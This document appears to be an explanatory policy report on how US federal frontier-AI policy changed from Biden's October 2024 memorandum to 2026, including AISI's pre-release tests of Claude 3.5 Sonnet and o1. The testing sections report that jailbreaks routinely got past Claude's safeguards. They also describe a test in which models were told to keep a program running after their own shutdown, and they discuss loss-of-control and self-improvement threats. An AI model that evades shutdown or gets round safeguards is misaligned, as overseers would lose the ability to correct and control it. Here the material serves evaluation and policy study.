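# How US federal policy on frontier AI changed after the October 2024 national security memorandum

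## Takeoff, frontier AI, and how to tell a change of belief from a change of priority

US federal policy on the most capable AI models changed course twice between October 2024 and June 2026. On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden signed NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to serve as the government's main contact with AI developers and to seek testing of new models before their public release. On June 3, 2025, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Within one week in June 2026, Trump set up a new form of pre-release testing and rescinded NSM-25.

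The renaming is the puzzling step, because the office lost the word "safety" from its name within eight months of the memorandum even though NIST (2025) kept it in place and Lutnick left it the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities. AI models had also kept improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a measure of the longest software tasks that AI agents can finish unaided half the time, where a task's length is the time a human professional would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On that trend, it would have roughly doubled for the best models between the memorandum and the renaming.

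Officials may have changed their takeoff beliefs, meaning how soon and how fast they expected AI to progress. Or they may have changed their political priorities, meaning how much weight they gave to aims such as safety, growth, free speech or beating a rival, whatever they expected of the technology. Knowing which one changed helps predict what the government will do next, because new evidence about AI can change beliefs, while priorities tend to change with elections.

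### The terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the best performance available at the time. Biden's memorandum defines it in nearly the same way, based on public benchmarks or similar assessments of performance. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one in 2026.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost any cognitive task. Forecasters use several variants of this definition, and the choice among them can affect a forecast more than any other factor. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". An official who calls AGI distant may be thinking of full automation of labor.

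Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, uses a similar division, in which fast takeoff lasts months or even minutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, which would still be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. The speed of takeoff is separate from the date of AGI, so someone can expect AGI within three years and a slow takeoff after it.

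The usual argument for fast takeoff rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. Suppose an AI system finds a way to train models with half the computing power. Its developer uses the freed computing power to train a better system, which finds the next efficiency gain sooner than its predecessor could have. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term whether the gains explode or fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents and computers, so no single program has to rewrite itself, and that AI assistance with research is not yet proof of a sustained loop.

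Whether such a loop would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a number, r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress slows if r is below 1, holds its pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Scarce computing power for experiments, tasks that prove hard to automate, and large training runs, which can take three months or more, could all slow progress.

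Evidence on this question grew a great deal during the period. Research from 2024 found that AI agents outperformed human experts on short research-engineering tasks, but that humans made better use of longer time budgets. Chan and colleagues report that by May 2026, AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues still judge that the productivity gains fall short of what an intelligence explosion would require, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. A careful official could therefore have changed their beliefs about takeoff between 2024 and 2026 without any change of politics. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026)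 notes that the field has no agreed measure of research automation, so careful officials could also disagree over the same figures.

### What a president can order, and what a successor can undo

An executive order is a written directive from the president, typically addressed to federal agencies. It has legal force only if it rests on a power the president already holds under Article II of the Constitution or a statute (Richards, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service, 2021). A national security memorandum is the same kind of directive under a different title. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took this view in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), reasoning that a directive's legal effect depends on the substance of the president's action rather than the form of the document. Such a memorandum can also contain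 classified material, and Biden put part of NSM-25 in a classified annex.

A later president can undo either instrument with a signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example from labor policy. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Explaining these reversals doesn't require assuming that anyone's beliefs about unions changed.

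The Office of Legal Counsel advised that executive orders and presidential directives both remain in force across a change of administration until a president acts. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, EO 14110, on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. NSM-25, which Biden had written to carry out an instruction in that order, stayed formally in force until June 5, 2026, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). NSM-25's survival for more than sixteen months is poor evidence that Trump's officials shared its outlook, and the first-day revocation of EO 14110 is poor evidence that anyone had weighed a forecast and rejected it.

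Presidential directives also have limits, which help explain why model testing has been voluntary under both presidents. A president can instruct the Commerce Department to build a testing program, but he would need a power from the Constitution or Congress to oblige a private company to hand over an unreleased model. Neither Biden in NSM-25 nor Trump in his 2026 testing order claimed such a power. Biden told AISI to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". Trump's order of June 2, 2026 (EO 14409; White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) invites developers to give the government early access to their most cyber-capable models and rules out reading that invitation as authority for mandatory licensing. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*,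 from the think tank CSIS, describes a similar constraint on Biden's plans for data centers and power supply, saying that the White House could lead and persuade but had "limited ability to command".

The word "voluntary" in a testing policy is therefore weak evidence of how worried policymakers were. The number of tests is also an unreliable guide, since it depends partly on what companies will agree to.

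### Why a single decision reveals so little

An invented example makes the problem precise. Let p be the probability that officials assign to fast takeoff, b the harm that oversight would avert if fast takeoff came, and c the cost of oversight as the government values it, including lost growth and delay. A government that weighs these things chooses oversight when

p × b > c

The numbers below are made up, and their units are arbitrary.

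| Invented case | p | b | c | p × b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Oversight |
| Officials think fast takeoff less likely | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | No oversight |
| Officials put a higher cost on oversight | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 20 | No oversight |
| Officials think oversight would achieve less | 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 8 | No oversight |

An outside observer sees only the last column. Cutting p to 0.05 ends oversight, and so does raising c to 30, but the first is a change of belief and the second a change of priority. Lowering b to 40 also ends it, and that would be a change of belief about whether testing works, while expectations of AI stay the same.

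An observer can infer from the choice only whether p is above or below c/b, which is 0.1 at the starting point. Belief could therefore fall from 0.2 to 0.11 with no visible effect on policy, while a further fall to 0.09 would end oversight, so the size of a policy change does not show how much belief has changed. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that two decisionmakers who accept identical forecasts may still choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

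The renaming of AISI shows how open this is to interpretation. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece from the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. By contrast, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

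The formula treats a belief in fast takeoff as a reason for oversight, but the same belief can equally be a reason to race. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt rivals into preemptive action. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a more protective argument for speed, which is that a leading power with a large margin would be able to use stabilizing measures during the period of fastest change. It also raises the possibility of accelerating algorithmic progress now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later.

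To include this in the invented example, let d be the extra loss a government would suffer if oversight left it behind during a fast takeoff. The total expected loss from oversight is then c + p × d, and the government chooses oversight only when p × (b − d) > c. With the starting values and d at 40, it still chooses oversight, because 12 is greater than 10. With d at 120 it never does, and the more likely it thinks a fast takeoff is, the more strongly it prefers to race. A government that drops safety tests and concentrates on its lead over China may therefore expect very fast progress.

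### Evidence that could separate belief from priority

Instructions to testers are among the more informative records because officials have to name the dangers they have in mind. NSM-25 directed AISI to examine cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but also whether a model could carry out malicious behavior on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models, which comes close to recursive self-improvement. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls for a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Keeping the weapons and leaving out autonomy looks more like doubt about takeoff than a general loss of interest in safety, which would presumably have led to cuts across the whole list. This inference is weak because "such as" leaves the list open, and an official could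 think fast takeoff quite likely and still not consider it demonstrable.

Statements about timelines are more direct, but officials seldom make them in a form that anyone could check. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet issued with the memorandum, based the policy on the premise that frontier advances would matter for national security "in the near future". In the memorandum, Biden cautioned that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but added that the drivers of recent progress showed "little sign of abating". These statements express a belief in continued progress, but they give no date for AGI and no view of what would happen afterward. Dates and probabilities would be more useful, especially if the same person gave them at two different times.

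Preparation takes more effort than talk, so it is better evidence of what officials believe. Sarma and colleagues recommend that agencies write contingency plans for early AGI and decide in advance which events would force a rethink, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Officials who expected fast takeoff would also want to see what was happening inside the companies, since acceleration could begin there long before it appeared in any product. But defense planners routinely prepare for unlikely disasters, so a contingency plan shows only that officials think the chance of fast takeoff is not negligible. Some preparation may also be in classified annexes that outsiders cannot see.

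Timing can also help distinguish a change of belief from a change of priority. If policy changes on inauguration day, with no new finding about AI to prompt it, a change of priorities or personnel is the natural explanation. A change of belief is more plausible when the policy changes in the middle of a president's term, soon after models gain a new ability. EO 14409 may be an example, since Trump signed it more than sixteen months into his term and wrote that advanced capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". However, its tests concern hacking, and officials can revise their view of what models do today without forming any view of takeoff.

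Four readings of the whole period are open:

- **Officials changed their minds.** The same people came to expect slower or faster progress, and their own statements before and after should differ.
- **Only priorities changed.** Forecasts stayed roughly where they were while the value that the government put on growth, speech or competition rose.
- **New officials brought a different belief.** The government's outlook changed although no individual's did. Agency documents can easily make this look like a change of mind, because the same agency issues them before and after.
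- **Beliefs moved later, under new evidence.** The turn of 2025 and the turn of 2026 would then need separate explanations.

More than one of these can be true. A new team might arrive in 2025 with a different forecast and different priorities, then revise the forecast a year later.

All of this evidence comes from people with reasons to shade what they say. An official courting investment has reason to play down takeoff, and one seeking a larger budget or tighter export controls has reason to play it up. Maher Bitar, a Biden national security official, said in advance that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once", and CSIS counted four: federal agencies, AI companies, allies and adversaries. The reasons a government gives in public can also remain incomplete for years. When the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, its written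 justification centered on China's military and weapons of mass destruction. In CSIS's view, a larger reason was the strategic importance of frontier AI, which the administration mostly left unstated in public until the memorandum appeared two years later.

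## The AI Safety Institute and its first model tests, 2023 to early 2025

Model testing was voluntary under Biden, but Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on the models they were building. The AI Safety Institute developed alongside this reporting requirement.

### What developers had to report

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set reporting rules for "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

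He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing such a model or planning to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, state who held the model's weights (the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs), and explain how they protected the training runs and the weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The rule did not require companies to run these tests.

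Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days.

The legal basis for the reporting rules was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the president demand information from companies for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security therefore had to justify the rules in terms of military supply. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) argued that defense manufacturers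 would need these models, so the government had to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and whether adversaries could misuse them. The bureau had already sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed collecting quarterly reports that would include developers' plans for the following six months.

Advance notice of large training runs would help officials who feared a fast takeoff, but a threshold based on computing power could miss signs of one. If AI systems found more efficient ways to train models, a new model could match its predecessor and still fall below the threshold. Biden partly allowed for this by telling the department to update the reporting conditions regularly, but he did not ask companies how much of their research AI systems were doing.

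### Why the institute went to NIST

The same week Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would create AISI within NIST to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, as NIST reported in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

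The founding announcement included no budget or headcount. In June 2024 slides published with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024), Kelly described her staff as people from frontier labs, universities and government who worked in San Francisco and Washington. AISI also drew on a consortium of outside organizations, which had more than 200 members when the department announced its launch in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* (Department of Commerce) and more than 280 by June 2024.

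NIST develops measurements and standards, and it has no power to license or ban AI models. Raimondo pointed to NIST's long history of developing standards, and Kelly called it the nation's premier measurement institute. NIST had already published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, and Biden had just told it to write guidelines for red-teaming. Its lack of regulatory power was probably an advantage too, because a company has less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a measurement laboratory than to an agency that could penalize it.

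Kelly planned to test frontier models directly, write guidance for developers and do research, for example on how models work internally. Testing would start with capabilities that could threaten national security. AISI's first major guidance was a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST, 2024), which NIST released on July 26, 2024, the day of Biden's 270-day deadline. It covers the risks to security, the economy and public health from misusing such models. Such guidance was voluntary, but it could have affected the compulsory reports, because Biden had told companies to report red-team results based on whatever guidance NIST produced.

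### The August 2024 agreements

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding with AISI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. AISI and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and AISI planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements.

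These memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST announced no minimum testing period, no duty for a company to act on the findings and no right for AISI to delay a release. Kelly called the agreements "just the start".

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI used its new access within weeks. It and the UK institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024, two days before Biden signed NSM-25. They later tested o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. Both developers acknowledged the tests in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024).

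The institutes gave each company their initial findings before it released its model, but NIST did not publish the Claude results until four weeks after the model's release, or the o1 results until 13 days after.

In many of the tests, the institutes ran the model as an agent, using a method described in their technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, along with a record of every step so far. The model proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next action. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

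The institutes compared the upgraded Claude with its June 2024 version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, although they did not run every model on every test. They later compared o1 with these same models and the upgraded Claude. The table gives the main results that they reported as percentages.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
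| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning tasks (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking challenges asked the model to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. It had ten attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. o1 showed the clearest gain, solving every public challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had, but the standard error on each score was about eight percentage points. The UK institute had only two challenges at expert level and none at nation-state level, so it could not have found the upper limit of a very strong model's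 abilities. "Apprentice-level" challenges require the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience. For that row, the technical report on o1 gives 46% in its opening summary but 36% in its results, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%.

For biology, AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical research skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory protocol. With access to software for handling genetic sequences, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and proteins. It matched them at reading tables and did significantly worse on cloning, protocols and scientific figures. o1 matched the experts only on tables and, when AISI took its most frequent answer over 20 tries, on cloning. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings.

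AISI then removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions. Scores generally fell, which suggests the models had gained some marks by ruling out wrong answers. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their technical report on o1 that AISI remained uncertain how the model's biological abilities would translate into real-world risks.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most worked. The UK institute also used private jailbreaks and found it could routinely get past the safeguards. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems, and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

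### Did the tests measure AI research?

AISI gave each model nine machine-learning problems, most with a working but mediocre solution, and asked it to do better. One problem was to train a program to identify marine wildlife in underwater photographs, and another was to make a language model produce text faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the baseline, and 100% meant matching the best human result. Claude averaged 57%, which was higher than its June version's average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

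The UK institute set longer tasks. One was to find the bugs in a training run, which would take an expert one to two hours. Another was to write an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large dataset, which would take about six hours. No model succeeded at the six-hour task in either round of tests.

These tasks were all AI engineering on small, self-contained problems. They did not require the models to choose a research question, design a new kind of model or pursue a project for weeks, which sustained recursive self-improvement would presumably require. Officials could therefore learn little from the scores about how fast takeoff might be.

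The scores also depended heavily on the setup. Between the two rounds, AISI raised the number of steps allowed per attempt from 60 to 100 and capped the total running time of the model's tools at two hours. The upgraded Claude's average score fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version's score on the task of making a language model faster fell from 47% to 3%. Because of such changes in setup, it is unsafe to compare the two rounds directly or to infer a trend in AI research ability from them.

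The decision to include these tasks is more informative than the results. The institutes wrote that measuring automated AI development helps in understanding "AI progress and AI risks generally" and whether a fairly harmless model could help someone build a dangerous one. AISI's staff were thus taking automated AI development seriously before NSM-25 made it part of the institute's formal duties, though this doesn't show that they expected a fast takeoff.

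In the o1 round, the UK institute also tested a skill related to loss of control. It told the model to ensure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the model was shut down, even if an adversary tried to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts and the upgraded Claude in 21%. The testers assigned this goal, so the results don't show whether either model would pursue it unprompted.

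### What the scores could not settle

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether either model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested for a limited period and spent far less on each task than a human worker would cost, so the models might have done better with more time and attempts. The version of o1 they received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but a better-optimized version of o1 might have scored higher.

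These test results are now out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, put average success on apprentice-level hacking tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The best model in these tests solved only about one in twenty of the UK institute's machine-learning tasks, so officials in late 2024 had much weaker evidence of automated AI research than officials had in 2026 from Anthropic's figures.

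### The taskforce and the case for the institute

Specialists from other federal agencies helped AISI test o1. Those from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and those from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

On November 20, 2024, AISI made this kind of cooperation regular by forming the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, members would jointly develop new tests and assess risks as part of carrying out NSM-25.

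NIST listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more". It did not name autonomy or automated AI research. Lutnick's similar omission in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of doubt about takeoff, since Biden's officials left the same subjects out of a public summary while AISI was testing for some of them.

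In October and November 2024, AISI also joined the British and Singaporean AI safety institutes in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions. NIST described this as practice in joint testing rather than a search for new results, and acknowledged that models were probably already scoring near the maximum on two of the three benchmarks.

The Claude results gave outsiders reason to want a stronger institute. The Center for AI Policy wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the findings on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions" and highlighted the importance of AISI's work. Yet AISI depended on the voluntary cooperation of the companies it tested. Its announced agreements covered only two companies, and either could presumably have withdrawn without penalty. The institute was also created at the president's direction, not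 by an act of Congress, which left it vulnerable when Trump revoked EO 14110.

NIST acknowledged that both tests were preliminary and done with "finite resources". It argued that each exercise would make the next one more precise, and the two institutes planned more extensive tests after release. Kelly defended testing more broadly by arguing that safety produces trust, trust gives people the confidence to adopt AI, and adoption speeds up innovation. Her argument does not depend on any forecast of takeoff, and it appeals to innovation, an aim the Trump administration later added to the institute's name.

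## The national security memorandum of October 2024

AISI was almost a year old when Biden signed NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. It had agreements with two companies and had tested one unreleased model. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), a senior official described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute. AISI was only a small part of the memorandum, though, which Biden addressed to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

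Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world's development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally. Safety testing comes under the first objective, alongside computing facilities and foreign talent. Biden argued that building tests early would be essential to getting the benefits of AI and keeping the US lead. Like Kelly's case for testing, this argument doesn't depend on expecting a fast takeoff.

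### What AISI and other agencies had to do

The instructions on testing are in section 3.3. Biden made AISI the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release. He also told the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified tests before release. These would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security had to evaluate it for that purpose themselves.

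Within 180 days, AISI had to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. If a developer agreed, AISI would look for capabilities that might threaten national security and send its findings and any suggested fixes to the developer, the president's national security adviser and, where appropriate, other agencies. Biden gave AISI no power to delay a release, so the developer would decide how to respond, but the White House would learn of any dangers AISI found before the public could use the model.

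If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. Agencies that tested AI systems had to share their results with AISI within 30 days of finishing.

AISI had to report to the president within 270 days, and at least once a year after that. The report would summarize its own safety assessments and any that others had shared with it, the cases where it thought a fix was necessary, and how well the fixes had worked. It also had to cover whether the available testing methods were good enough, which was useful because the tests of Claude and o1 had shown how much a score could depend on the setup.

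Biden assigned the classified tests to agencies that held the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) would test whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, gave a reason for this division in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), which collects expert comments on the memorandum. He wrote that unclassified assessments have obvious limits for risks such as nuclear proliferation, and that government data on these subjects can make a model considerably more capable.

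The memorandum's most detailed instructions were for the Energy Department. It had to develop automated tests, a way for people to probe models by hand, and secure ways to move a company's model into government facilities. It then had to finish its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. The department would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might make it more capable, because anyone who stole the model's weights could make the same changes.

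The table shows the main testing tasks, with deadlines counted from the day Biden signed.

| Task | Agency | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Develop rapid classified tests for cyber threats | NSA | 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
| Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department | 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
| Seek tests of at least two frontier models before release | AISI | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
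| Issue guidance for developers on testing and managing risks | AISI | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| Develop or recommend ways to measure general capabilities | AISI | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| Complete first nuclear evaluations of a frontier model | Energy Department | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | 210 days (May 22, 2025) |
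| Report to the president, then at least yearly | AISI | 270 days (July 21, 2025) |
| Report to the president on nuclear risks, then at least yearly | Energy Department | 270 days (July 21, 2025) |

Biden first asked for a plan to test AI models for chemical and biological weapons risks. The plan had to address the danger that other countries would mistake the tests for weapons development.

### The capabilities to test

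For the tests due within 180 days, Biden required AISI to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". AISI could also test for other risks it identified.

Autonomous malicious behavior could mean two things. A criminal might tell a model to empty a bank account and leave it to plan and carry out every step, or a model might pursue a harmful goal that nobody had given it. Testers can measure the skills needed for both by assigning the model a harmful task, as the UK institute did when it told o1 to make a program survive a shutdown. To learn whether a model would do such a thing unprompted, they would have to watch it without that instruction. Biden asked about capabilities, so he probably had the skills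 in mind, but his definition of AI safety was broader and covered harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models".

Biden's officials did not all treat loss of control as a pressing danger. In a report on foundation models, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, referred to the "as-yet speculative risk" that AI systems will evade human control. A government may reasonably test for a danger it considers unproven, so autonomy's place on AISI's list is not evidence that the department expected models to escape control soon.

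The last item on the list, whether an AI system could do the work of an AI developer, comes close to a test for recursive self-improvement. To build another model without help, a system would have to gather data, write training code, run experiments, fix what went wrong and judge the result. Human researchers do the same things to build a better model, so a system that could do them all well would have many of the skills that recursive self-improvement requires.

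Two hypothetical models show what the wording leaves out. Model A takes a freely available model and, without human help, trains it to write malicious software. It clearly meets Biden's description because it has automated the development of a dangerous model, but the new model is no better at AI research than model A, so the process stops there. Model B is no help with weapons or hacking, but it can halve the cost of training its successor, which can do the same for the next model. Model B matters far more for takeoff, yet a tester who read the text narrowly could pass over it, because "such capabilities" refers back to cyberattacks, weapons and malicious autonomy. The main concern seems to have been the spread of dangerous models rather than the acceleration of AI progress.

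Even on a broader reading, the test would not have shown how fast takeoff might be. To estimate r, the returns to research effort, testers would need to compare that effort with progress over several generations of models, and Biden did not ask for figures on either.

The timing of AISI's tests was also a limitation. AISI would test models before public release, but a developer can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it.

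Elsewhere in section 3.3, Biden told AISI to advise developers on measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and automated cyberattacks, but he did not list autonomy or automated AI development either. He also did not assign any agency a classified test for them. AISI could have added them to its guidance because the list was open-ended. But the memorandum gave them less prominence than weapons and hacking, which is another reason not to read Lutnick's 2025 statement as a reversal.

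### What the text assumes about speed

In section 1(e), Biden named four drivers of AI progress: algorithmic improvements that build on one another, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest in research, and larger sets of training data. He wrote that they showed "little sign of abating", but concluded only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

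These two statements are compatible because the first is mostly about the inputs to AI research and the second is about the results. Companies could keep spending more on chips and data while each new model improved less than the last. The word "may" therefore doesn't have to signal doubt, but it makes the prediction so loose that almost any outcome would fit it, from a fast takeoff within a few years to a long plateau.

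AI systems themselves are not among the four drivers. They could contribute to "compounding algorithmic improvements", but Biden did not mention this. He extrapolated from the previous decade, when people did the research and companies paid for more computing power. The argument for fast takeoff depends on AI taking over the research, which would break that trend.

The schedule also suits gradual progress. Biden asked several agencies to report yearly on their work under the memorandum for at least five years, and asked department heads to review their AI guidance annually. If progress accelerated as sharply as Chan and colleagues think possible, a yearly report would be out of date long before the next one. Biden did tell agencies to "learn quickly" and adapt to new developments. Yearly reporting is normal in government, so the schedule is only weak evidence of what anyone expected.

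Withers drew a bolder forecast from the same passage. He thought that by 2030 developers would train frontier models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He considered it reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where models had so far disappointed. His colleague Paul Scharre welcomed the passage as an important acknowledgment that developers were building ever larger and more general models. Both comments were about scaling up existing methods, which could produce very capable AI without a feedback loop.

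Neither "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) nor "superintelligence" appears in the public text of the memorandum. Biden defined eight terms in it, including "AI safety" and "frontier AI model", and took others from EO 14110. The 33 definitions in that order include neither AGI nor superintelligence. The closest term in the memorandum is "general-purpose", which describes how many kinds of task a system can do and does not imply that it does them as well as a person.

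A practical reason to avoid the term AGI was that experts disagree about what would count as AGI, whereas an agency can identify a frontier model by comparing its benchmark scores with those of other models. The classified annex might contain more about AGI, although an official told reporters that it mainly addressed threats from adversaries. Biden did not openly base his policy on the arrival of AGI, but the public text does not show what he and his advisers privately expected.

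### A plan for competing with China

Much of the memorandum is about staying ahead of other countries. Biden warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He did not name China, but CSIS judged that most of the document was about outcompeting it. On the press call, an official said that failing to adopt AI could expose the country to "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China".

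Computing power came first in the memorandum, with Biden writing that the country had to keep developing the world's most sophisticated AI chips and building its most advanced computing facilities. The Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities. An official told reporters that, as a matter of policy, the memorandum also supported existing export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and continued efforts to stop countries from evading them.

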